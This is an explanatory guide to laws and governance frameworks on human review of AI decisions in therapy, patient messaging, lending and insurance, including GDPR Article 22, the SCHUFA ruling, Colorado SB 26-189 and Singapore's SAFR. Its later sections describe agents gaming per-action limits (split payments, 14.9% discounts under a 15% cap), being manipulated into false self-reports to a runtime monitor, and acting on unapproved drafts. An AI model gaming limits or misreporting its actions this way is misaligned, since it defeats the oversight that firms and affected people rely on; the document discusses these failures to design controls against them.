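Illinois has one of the strictest laws on AI in mental health care. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, lets only licensed professionals provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and for supporting tasks such as keeping notes, but they need the client's written consent if the AI records or transcribes the session. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

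Under the act, a therapist may have AI draft a treatment plan but must review and approve it before using it. AI may not make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate with clients therapeutically or detect their emotions, even with a therapist's approval. A clinic that runs a counseling chatbot therefore can't comply by having a therapist read the transcripts each evening.

Maine followed in April 2026 with HB 2082. According to Silverboard and colleagues, mental health professionals there may use AI only for administrative and limited supplementary purposes, and AI may not make treatment decisions or interact with patients independently. Arizona's rule, which takes effect January 1, 2027, is much lighter. It requires behavioral health professionals to get a client's informed consent before providing services that involve AI.

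These laws make the most sense for conversations that can't wait for approval. A client who mentions suicide to a chatbot at midnight gets an answer within seconds, and a therapist who reads the exchange the next morning may be too late. But many people can't find or afford a therapist, and without a chatbot they may get no help. The Illinois act exempts peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so some people will turn to products that face less oversight.

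### Messages to patients

Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 1, 2025, a clinic or hospital that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must say that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a person. A clinician's review is optional, but the clinic or hospital can leave out both statements if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't apply to administrative messages, such as appointment reminders and bills.

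For example, the surgeon's office might use AI to explain a spinal scan to the patient. The office can send the explanation without the disclosure if the surgeon reads it first. A receptionist's review isn't enough, because a receptionist isn't a licensed or certified provider.

Avoiding the disclosure is a small benefit for the work that review requires. A hospital that sends a thousand messages a day would need almost 17 hours of clinicians' time to read each one for a minute, while software can add a disclosure to all of them with almost no effort. The law also doesn't specify how carefully the provider must read. A hospital that cares about accuracy should send messages about new diagnoses and changes in treatment to a clinician and add the disclosure to the rest. For a chatbot, the disclosure is the only practical choice, and it must stay on the screen throughout the conversation.

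| Task | Source of authority | Status | What may run without a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for diabetic eye disease, US | FDA authorization of the device | Since 2018 | The diagnosis, within the intended use |
| Advice to clinicians from exempt software, US | 2016 statute; FDA guidance | Statute binding; guidance revised January 2026 | The recommendation, but not the decision |
| Sorting suspected skin cancers, England | European device approval; NICE recommendation | Recommended from May 2025 for up to three years | Removing benign lesions from the urgent pathway |
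| Renewing prescriptions, Utah (Doctronic) | State waiver | In phase one seven months after launch | Nothing in phase one; renewals of listed drugs later |
| First acne prescriptions, Utah (Nolla) | State waiver | Until October 5, 2027 | Listed creams and gels, after the first 100 patients |
| Prescriptions in online care, China | 2022 trial rules | Binding | No prescriptions |
| Therapy, Illinois | State statute | Binding since August 2025 | Administrative work |
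| Therapy, Maine | State statute | Enacted April 2026 | Administrative work |
| Clinical messages, California | AB 3030 | Binding since January 2025 | Any message that carries the disclosure |

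## What the law accepts as a human review

Many rules require a person to review a decision but don't define what counts as a review. Colorado's coverage law, for instance, requires "human review and approval" of a medical denial but doesn't list what the reviewer must read. Privacy and AI laws that apply across industries are more detailed. Lenders and insurers can use the combined requirements of these laws as a checklist, even where the laws don't bind them.

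In the EU, the UK and California, a real human review before a decision takes effect can keep it outside the rules on automated decisions. Colorado's definition instead covers the review that people can ask for after a decision has gone against them.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. One example in the GDPR's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right works as a ban, so people don't have to invoke it. A firm may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents.

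The rule is stricter for health data. A European insurer's AI agent could decide coverage on its own only if the patient explicitly consented or a law serving a substantial public interest allowed it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the European Commission has tried to change the interpretation of Article 22 as a ban, so firms should check the current text.

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), written by the EU's data protection authorities, set out what counts as human involvement. Human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision (Hunton Andrews Kurth, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*). A firm whose employees rubber-stamp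 automatically generated profiles is still making solely automated decisions (IAPP, *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*).

If a person asks for human intervention, the reviewer must assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. For the car loan, that would include the applicant's explanation that the payslip covers two weeks.

The Dutch data protection authority advised the government in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) that an official who reviews a system's output must know how the system works. Its later guidance, announced in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the reviewer's decision. Reviewers must also consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy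 Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) reported that, under the draft guidance, an organization may not shift responsibility for the whole process onto the reviewer. For example, a lender that gives its loan officers too little time to review each case can't blame them for the errors they miss as a result.

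In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, mainly for automatically suspending drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Whatever the courts decide, a policy of human review is weak evidence unless the firm can also show that someone reviewed the disputed decisions.

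### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sells scores that predict whether consumers will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions.

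A German court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether producing the score was already an automated decision. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges reasoned as follows:

1. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if it is based solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects.
2. The word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability.
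3. SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, which nobody disputed.
4. The score significantly affected the applicant, since the German court had found that a low one led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".
5. A narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally wouldn't have the information.

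The Court concluded that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Producing such a score is therefore unlawful unless an Article 22 exception applies.

### A clerk who signs after the score

The judgment leaves open what happens if a bank clerk looks at the score and then signs the refusal. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the ruling to cover banks whose staff were involved but followed the score in almost all decisions. This is a reasonable inference from step 4, but the judges didn't discuss the staff's work.

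The bank should ask whether it relies so heavily on the bureau's score that the score itself is an automated decision. It should separately ask whether the clerk contributes enough to keep the bank's own refusal from being an automated decision.

Suppose 1,000 applicants score below the bank's cutoff and its clerks refuse 990 of them. The score then very probably counts as an automated decision, even though clerks signed the refusals. If the clerks saw only the score, the bank's refusals are probably solely automated too. But if the clerks read the payslips and bank statements and lend to 200 of the 1,000, the bank has a good argument that neither the score nor its refusals are solely automated decisions. The Court set no threshold between these cases, and Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* rightly raises the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice.

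A high refusal rate doesn't prove that the clerks were careless, because careful reviewers should often agree with a reliable score. The bank will need other evidence of their work, such as a record of the documents they opened.

The loan agent in the running case calls the lender's own credit model, so the fifth step of the Court's reasoning is less persuasive here. There is no gap to close if the lender holds all the information needed to explain the score. The other four steps still fit. Even without that reasoning, a clerk's token signature would leave the lender's final decision solely automated.

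Some lenders would do better to accept that their decisions are automated and spend the staff time on applicants who ask for a review. They would need to show that automation is necessary for the contract or obtain explicit consent, and they would have to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that a firm can't refuse to give this explanation just by citing trade secrets, Rijo notes. EU lenders have to be ready for reviews anyway, since the Consumer Credit Directive lets borrowers request one even if a person made the decision.

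### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems and mainly concerns their design. As far as is appropriate for the system, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
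- stop it safely.

Article 26 adds that firms using such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

This list is more specific than the guidelines on Article 22 about what a reviewer should know about the system, but less specific about the individual case. A loan officer could understand the credit model, know about automation bias and be able to stop the system, yet never see the applicant's payslips. A lender therefore needs to meet both sets of requirements.

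The high-risk category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, so it covers the loan agent. It also includes systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A private insurer's coverage agent probably falls outside that entry, because it decides whether an operation is necessary rather than assessing risk or setting prices. An agent that decides on healthcare benefits for a public authority could fall under a different entry. AI in medical devices is generally high-risk if an independent body has to assess the device before it is sold.

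None of these duties applies yet. The EU amended the act in July 2026, and the changes took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The duties for medical devices may change before then, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move these products to a list with much lighter duties under the act.

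Lenders have a reason to consider Article 14 of the EU AI Act before 2027. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, uses the article to help explain the purpose of human involvement under the GDPR, which already applies.

### The UK's 2025 act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on February 5, 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, says in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that a decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". To judge whether human involvement is meaningful, a firm must consider how much the decision relied on profiling,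 which includes credit scoring.

UK law now generally allows significant automated decisions if the firm tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A UK lender has little reason to stage a token review, since its AI agent can lawfully refuse a car loan on its own if those safeguards work. Decisions that use health data remain restricted, so an insurer has less freedom.

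According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a person counts as involved only if they can influence the decision before it takes effect. A loan officer who reopens a refused application provides one of the safeguards, but the original refusal still counts as automated.

The details are still unsettled. The regulator published draft guidance in March 2026, citing evidence in the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) that organizations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The Information Commission, which replaced the ICO in September, still called its guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on November 13. A statutory code will follow, and the regulator was collecting evidence on AI agents for it until November 20, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November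 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulator has written one of the clearest definitions. Its rules on automated decisions apply from January 1, 2027 to technology that makes a significant decision without human involvement. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, a reviewer must:

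- know how to interpret and use the technology's output;
- review and analyze that output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Kegler Brown points out that a business that misses any of the three requirements has made the decision without human involvement. It must therefore notify people beforehand and usually let them opt out, though it can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a person who has authority to overturn the decision.

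California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) mostly don't cover the two running cases, even though Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* lists decisions on lending and healthcare services as significant decisions. The state's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and this includes most of a loan applicant's file. It also exempts medical information covered by federal or state medical privacy law. These exemptions mostly depend on the type of data rather than the type of company, so a bank that uses AI to screen job applicants could still be subject to the rules.

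The definition is still useful to a lender, who can turn its three parts directly into audit questions. The second part rules out a reviewer who sees only the score.

### Colorado's right to a review

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed on May 14, 2026, repealed and replaced the state's 2024 AI act and applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. If an automated system materially influenced a decision against someone, that person can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". This right applies even if a clerk signed off on the decision, because the system need only have been a more than trivial factor that affected the outcome.

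The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must:

- consider the relevant "primary evidence" that is available;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not "default to the system output";
- have enough information to understand what the output is for, its main limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

The requirement to consider primary evidence is the most useful part for the car loan. Checking the score against the monthly income that the agent extracted from the payslip wouldn't be enough, because the primary evidence is the payslip itself.

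The law has no general exemption for banks. A lender can often use its federal refusal letter to meet the notice requirements, but the letter doesn't replace the review. The main limit is that lenders have to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". This might excuse a lender from spending an hour on a dispute over a $50 credit limit, but it would be a weak reason for not checking one payslip before refusing an $8,000 loan.

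This law mostly does not apply to the coverage agent. The law exempts organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, except in employment decisions and some financial assistance. It also exempts medical devices that the FDA oversees, and it treats insurers as complying if they are subject to an existing Colorado law on algorithms. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the firm 60 days to correct a violation.

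The attorney general must adopt rules on the review by January 1, so lenders should check them before settling their process. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law's start. Any delay seems fairly unlikely to last long, because the new law made many of xAI's claims moot, as National Law Review explains.

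| Law | Applies from | Does it cover the car loan? | Does it cover the spinal operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | In force | Yes | Yes, with stricter rules for health data |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | December 2, 2027 for credit and insurance | Yes | Probably not, if the insurer is private |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | February 5, 2026 | Yes | Yes, with stricter rules for health data |
| California's rules on automated decisions | January 1, 2027 | Mostly exempt | Mostly exempt |
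| Colorado SB 26-189 | January 1, 2027 | Yes | Mostly exempt |

### A five-part test

No single law contains the whole of the following test, but a reviewer who passes it should satisfy most of them:

- *Information.* The reviewer can see the evidence about this person and the main factors behind the system's output. Colorado is the most explicit about this.
- *Competence.* The reviewer knows the subject and how to interpret the output. All the definitions require this in some form, and some health coverage laws also require a license.
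- *Time.* The reviewer has long enough to examine the evidence. This has the thinnest legal basis, since only the Dutch guidance addresses time pressure directly, but nobody can consider evidence they have no time to open.
- *Authority.* The reviewer can change the result without needing permission from someone who will routinely refuse it.
- *Independence.* The reviewer forms a view of their own and doesn't suffer for disagreeing with the system. Colorado's ban on defaulting to the output and Article 14's concern with automation bias both point to this.

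In a hypothetical case, a loan officer's screen shows the applicant's name, a low score and a button marked "approve", which confirms the agent's recommendation to refuse the loan. The officer has 400 cases to clear in a seven-hour day.

The officer lacks the necessary information because the screen shows neither the payslip nor the income figure. The officer's competence is harder to judge. Twenty years of lending experience would help the officer spot a fortnightly payslip, but it doesn't help when the screen shows only a score, and the officer may never have learned what the score leaves out. The officer has about a minute per case, which might be enough to glance at one document but not to compare payslips with several months of deposits.

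Authority depends on what officers can do in practice, not only on their job description. The lender's policy may allow them to overrule the agent, but this screen offers no way to do it. If officers have to email a manager to stop a refusal, few will do so with 399 other cases waiting. Their independence is also in doubt because they see the agent's recommendation before forming a view. If the lender questions officers only when they disagree with the agent, it gives them a reason to agree.

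Adding a "reject" button would give the officer the power to disagree, but the officer would still have no evidence to base that decision on.

If the lender leaves the screen as it is, the legal result depends on where the applicant lives. In the EU, the refusal would probably be solely automated, and unlawful unless an exception applied. In the UK, it would also be solely automated, but the lender could defend it if the safeguards worked. In Colorado, the applicant could ask for a human review starting in January, and sending the case back to the same screen wouldn't count as one.

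## Choosing where a person must approve in a multi-step workflow

The loan officer with 400 cases and one button needs a better screen, but moving the checkpoint might help more. Officers could review only the applications where the recorded income doesn't match the deposits in the applicant's account, instead of confirming every refusal. There would be far fewer of these, and an officer would see the misread payslip before the error reached the credit score. A firm has to go through its workflow step by step to find where checks like this belong.

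### A procedure for placing checkpoints

1. List every step the agent can take.
2. Mark the steps that change someone's rights, money or medical treatment.
3. Mark the steps that nobody can undo.
4. Write down the legal rule that applies to each step.
5. Choose a control for each step, and name the person responsible for it.

Listing the steps is harder for an agent than for ordinary software, because an agent chooses its steps as it goes. *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's results depend on the path it takes, and that many serious failures, such as skipped approvals, happen along the way. A list of what the agent usually does will miss these. Starting from the agent's tools is safer, since it can't affect anything outside itself without one. A loan agent with access to email and the payment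 system can send messages and move money, whatever plan it makes. The list should also include the ways an agent can leave a case unfinished, such as asking for another document or closing an application as incomplete.

Some steps, such as reading the payslip, change nothing by themselves but supply a fact that later decisions rely on. These steps deserve a separate mark because a mistake in one can decide the case.

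When a firm marks which steps in a workflow can't be undone, it should consider the effects on the person as well as its own records. A lender can reopen a refused application in a minute, but by then the applicant may have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere. An insurer can reverse a denial on appeal, but the patient may have spent months in pain waiting for treatment.

The legal rule comes before any judgment about risk. If the law reserves a decision for a physician, the insurer can't give it to the agent because the amounts are small. For the remaining steps, the choice mostly follows from the marks:

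- If a step has serious effects and nobody can undo it, a person should approve it first, unless a fixed limit keeps the possible harm small.
- If it has serious effects but people can reverse them, the agent can act while staff check a sample and reopen cases on request.
- If later steps rely on it, separate software should check it and send doubtful cases to a person.
- Other steps need only a log.

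Naming a person responsible for each control prevents a common problem in credit decisions, where teams can blame each other when a customer challenges the result. The Responsible AI Institute's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* describes firms where this can happen because the product team owns the model, engineering owns the infrastructure and compliance owns the policy.

The firm will have to revisit its decision about where a person must approve. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) recommends reauthorizing an agent whenever its model, its workflow or a connected service changes, instead of waiting for a periodic review. A Colorado insurer will often have to revise its disclosure to the state at the same time.

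### Approval points in Singapore's general framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media, has published one of the more practical guides to this choice. It launched the framework in January 2026 for organizations in every sector. Compliance is voluntary, though organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law notes. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends human approval for:

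- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making final decisions in healthcare;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending communications or making payments;
- unusual behavior, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work;
- actions that the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

A firm should decide whether a person must approve a message based on the message's effect. A refusal letter may lead the applicant to try another lender, so a person should approve it. Read literally, the entry on communications would also require approval for every email that confirms receipt of an application, but those emails can be sent without it.

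One of IMDA's case studies shows how a firm can sort actions into tiers. Dayos, which makes software that automates office work, built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, on its own, with an audit every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

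Firms easily overlook that last tier. If nobody can realistically review a dangerous step, the firm can choose not to give the agent the tool needed to perform it.

Dayos's lowest tier is less convincing because it treats access requests as fully reversible. An intruder who obtains a password can copy files within minutes, and changing the password again won't undo that. The agent also judges how urgent and complex each request is, so a request it misreads could bypass the engineer. A lender should sort cases by facts that its agent can't alter, such as the size of the loan.

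### How SAFR checks each action

A list of approval points has no effect unless software enforces it each time the agent acts. On July 3, 2026, Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper on how financial firms could do this. "Runtime" means while the agent is working, as opposed to tests before launch or audits afterwards. MAS developed the paper with eight companies, which PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists as Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

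Under SAFR, an agent can't act directly. It first submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that use this record:

- *Agent identity.* The system confirms that the proposal comes from an agent on the firm's register before it checks anything else.
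- *Controls repository.* This is the firm's store of rules, which it draws from regulation, its own policies, product terms and customers' instructions.
- *Disposition engine.* This software compares the proposed action with the rules and assigns one of four outcomes.
- *Audit log.* Each decision goes into a record that staff can add to but can't alter without leaving signs of it.

A workflow can execute an action automatically, let it proceed but flag it ("observe"), pause it for a person's approval ("escalate"), or refuse it. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors for choosing among these four outcomes: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Some rules, such as a limit on the amount, give a yes or no, while others, such as a check on the quality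 of the evidence, are often probabilistic.

Suppose the loan agent proposes to pay out the $8,000. The system identifies the agent and looks up the lender's rules. One rule requires a loan officer's approval above $5,000, so the engine escalates the payment. A $3,000 loan to the applicant's own account might go through automatically, but if the applicant had changed that account the day before, the engine might escalate that loan too. The engine would refuse a payment to an account in someone else's name. The log would hold the envelope, the agent's mandate, the rules the engine applied, the outcome and its reason, and the time each stage took.

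Only escalation gives a person control before an action happens. With "observe", a person looks only after the action, such as a payment, has gone through, so a California insurer couldn't use that outcome for a medical denial. SAFR also covers only the moment before an action, so a European lender would still have to build the review that borrowers can request after a refusal.

The greatest weakness is that the agent supplies the envelope. Boksic notes the white paper's warning that an attacker could manipulate an agent into submitting a false but consistent account of its work. He recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's calls to other systems. Boksic's company, Treblle, sells software that makes such records, but the advice is sound. The comparison still wouldn't catch the misread payslip, because the record would correctly show that the agent opened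 the document and extracted a figure, but not that the figure was wrong.

Fintech News Singapore reports that firms can build SAFR into the agent or use a gateway that intercepts the agent's outgoing calls. A gateway is probably the better choice for an agent from an outside vendor, because the firm may not be able to change the agent's code.

### What status SAFR has

SAFR is an industry framework. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and doesn't anticipate future expectations. PYMNTS's description of MAS as "asking banks to check" an agent's identity and limits is therefore too strong. In August, MAS answered a question about whether SAFR could become mandatory without committing to it, according to Fintech News Singapore. MAS's broader guidelines on AI risk management also cover agents, so examiners in Singapore are more likely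 to use those.

Vendors already advertise their products as matching SAFR. Akka's *Agentic AI for regulated finance*, for example, maps each SAFR component to a feature of the company's platform. This may save a bank some work, but the bank still has to write the rules. A buyer or auditor should ask to see those rules. As *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out, outsiders can't otherwise inspect the limits that a runtime control enforces.

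There is also little public evidence yet on decisions like those in the two running cases. The use cases that MAS listed in its announcement, reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), involve payments, document review in wealth management, and drafting material for clients. None involves refusing a customer a loan or a claim.

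SAFR and IMDA's framework use mostly the same criteria for requiring approval, including the stakes, reversibility and unusual behavior. IMDA's list helps a designer choose approval points before launch. SAFR's engine decides case by case while the agent is running, so an agent might pay a known recipient without approval but need approval to send the same amount to a new one. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) also recommends this approach, with automatic payment for small, pre-approved purchases and escalation for new recipients or unusual amounts.

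If a firm only weighs regulatory sensitivity against SAFR's other four factors, a small, reversible action could score low enough to run automatically even though the law reserves it for a person. The controls repository should hold these legal requirements as fixed rules that no score can override.

### The loan agent, step by step

The following table applies the procedure to a US lender. The $5,000 threshold is the lender's own choice.

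| Step | What it changes | Can anyone undo it? | Rule | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect documents | Nothing yet, but later steps rely on it | Yes | Regulation B requires a decision or a notice of what is missing | Automated check for missing pages |
| Verify income | Nothing yet, but later steps rely on it | Yes, until the decision | No specific rule | Separate software compares income with deposits; a person checks mismatches |
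| Calculate the score | Nothing yet, but the decision relies on it | Yes, until the decision | Model risk guidance, if the lender is a bank | Experts validate the model; no approval for each case |
| Approve the loan | The applicant's debts and the lender's money | Yes, until the applicant accepts | No general rule requires a person | Agent decides within fixed limits on amount and terms |
| Refuse the loan | The applicant's access to credit | Only partly | Regulation B requires specific, accurate reasons | Agent decides; staff check a sample and reopen files on request |
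| Notify the applicant | What the applicant does next | No | Regulation B | Software takes the reasons from the recorded factors |
| Pay out the money | The lender's money | Rarely, if it goes to the wrong account | No general rule; the Financial Stability Board's approval triggers are voluntary | Loan officer approves amounts above $5,000 |

The loan officer's final approval protects the lender against fraud and mistaken payments, but it doesn't help refused applicants, because their files never reach the officer. The income check matters much more to them. The agent already compares payslips with deposits and still got the income wrong, so a second comparison has to come from separate software that adds up a month's pay independently. That software would find about twice the recorded income and send the file to a person.

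A lender that worries more about wrongful refusals than about fraud could also have officers approve refusals just below the cutoff. In the EU, it would also have to tell applicants of their right to a human review and keep staff available to do it.

### The coverage agent, step by step

For the spinal operation, the table assumes an insurer that follows California law.

| Step | What it changes | Can anyone undo it? | Rule | Control |
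|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Nothing yet, but later steps rely on it | Yes | No specific rule | Automated check of the patient and procedure |
| Retrieve the records | Nothing yet, but later steps rely on it | Yes, until the decision | The professional must consider the patient's history | Agent lists missing and unreadable pages |
| Match records with criteria | Nothing yet, but the physician may rely on it | Yes, until the decision | Software must use the patient's own records | Each finding links to a page; "not found" differs from "not met" |
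| Ask for more information | How soon treatment can start | No, lost time is gone | A professional must decide on delays over medical need | Agent may ask once for a specific document; a clinician decides on anything further |
| Recommend a result | Nothing yet, but it may sway the physician | Yes | California allows it | Screen hides it until the physician records a view |
| Approve | Treatment and the insurer's money | Not after the operation | Software may approve | Agent approves clear cases; staff check a sample |
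| Deny or reduce | Treatment | An appeal can reverse the decision but not the delay | Only a licensed professional may decide | Physician decides from the whole file |
| Notify the patient and surgeon | What they do next | No | A denial sent to a doctor must name the professional responsible | Software releases a denial only after the physician's decision |

In Texas, a cautious insurer would change the rows for matching the records and recommending a result, and could keep the other controls.

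The tables require a person's approval at only a few steps. That is reasonable if the approvers see the information they need, but an agent can get around a well-placed checkpoint in several ways without breaking any rule.

### When an early step settles the outcome

The physician decides every denial after reading a file that the agent prepares. If the agent leaves out the faxed therapy notes and nothing in the file shows that they exist, the physician will probably deny the operation despite having full authority to approve it.

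Telling reviewers to be more careful, the usual answer, doesn't help a physician notice a document that isn't in the file. The file should show where the agent searched and which pages it couldn't read. Separate software can compare the number of pages that arrived with the number the agent processed. When a denial depends on missing evidence, someone should also ask the surgeon's office for it first, since one phone call about the physical therapy would settle the matter.

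Adding a human check earlier in the workflow can also help. At Bank of Singapore, an AI system drafts memos on where a client's wealth came from. According to IMDA, people check its work after it has assessed the income and financial documents, and they also approve the final result. X0PA, a recruitment software company, keeps human checkpoints at both shortlisting and final selection. If recruiters approved only the final choice, they would not see a good candidate whom the AI agent had left off the shortlist.

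Ranking can have the same effect as leaving something out. Suppose a bank's agent ranks 500 money laundering alerts a day and investigators have time to open only the top 100. The agent hasn't closed the other 400, so the log contains no decision about them. The Responsible AI Institute describes this kind of outcome as one where "no one made the decision at all." SAFR wouldn't help here, because its engine examines proposed actions and the agent hasn't proposed any for the unopened alerts.

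The bank should treat the cutoff itself as a decision. It should require an outcome for every alert by a fixed date and have investigators open some low-ranked alerts at random. If they open 20 a day and 2% of the low-ranked alerts deserve a report, they have about an 87% chance of finding at least one of those in a five-day week. These checks would reveal a badly ranked queue fairly soon, but they would miss most of the reportable alerts. If investigators keep finding reportable activity in the sample, the bank needs to fix the ranking or hire more investigators.

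### Small actions that add up

A threshold for each action is easy to enforce but easy to avoid, as with the $8,000 loan paid in two installments. An agent may do this without bad intentions, by trying smaller amounts after the payment system rejects the full one.

Limits can also fail when every action is separate and genuine. *DIR Governance*, a developer's documentation for a system that controls agents, describes an agent allowed to offer discounts of up to 15%. It learns to offer everyone 14.9%, which stays within the limit on each sale but ruins the business over hundreds of sales. A loan agent allowed to reduce interest rates slightly to win customers could do the same.

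The remedy is to limit totals as well as single actions. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorizes a ceiling for the whole transfer, and hardware blocks anything beyond the agent's authority. A lender could set similar ceilings for each applicant, each receiving account and each day. If it normally pays out about $400,000 a day, it might stop the agent at $500,000 until a person has looked into the increase. The total must include payments by every agent, or two agents could each stay under the limit while together exceeding it.

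Limiting the total an agent can cut without review doesn't satisfy a law that applies to each decision. Suppose an insurer let its agent cut therapy requests by one session without review and sent larger cuts to a clinician. In California, even a one-session cut requires a licensed professional if the reason is medical, so that threshold would be unlawful even if the agent cut few sessions in total.

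### When another agent acts on a draft

A checkpoint can also fail because other parts of the workflow can read the draft before anyone approves it. For example, the coverage agent might save a proposed denial in the shared case file for the physician to review. A scheduling agent might then read the file, find the word "denied" and cancel the operating room booking. If the physician approves the operation an hour later, the next free slot could be six weeks away.

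Part of the remedy is to limit what a chain of agents can do together. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting an agent's authority to what everyone in the chain has permission to do. An agent that writes letters then couldn't send a denial on instructions from the coverage agent, which has no authority to deny an operation.

This rule wouldn't stop the scheduling agent, which is allowed to cancel bookings without approval. Its mistake was acting on a draft, so the insurer needs to keep drafts where other agents can't see them. IMDA similarly suggests limiting the memory that agents share and having them exchange structured messages instead of free text. A message with a field for the physician's decision is much harder to misread than a draft letter. The scheduling agent should cancel only if that field contains a denial.

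The insurer should also record every handoff between agents. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* argues that a single unrecorded handoff limits how well a firm can audit a whole network of agents. Without a record of what the scheduling agent read, the insurer might blame the surgeon's office for the cancellation.

### Delays that work as denials

IMDA recommends that a system refuse an action by default if the approver can't be reached. This is clearly right for the $8,000 payment, which can wait until a loan officer returns. It is also right for the denial letter, but the patient still goes without the operation while the letter is held. If the physician is away for two weeks, the patient is no better off than after a denial, and may be worse off because there may be no formal decision to appeal.

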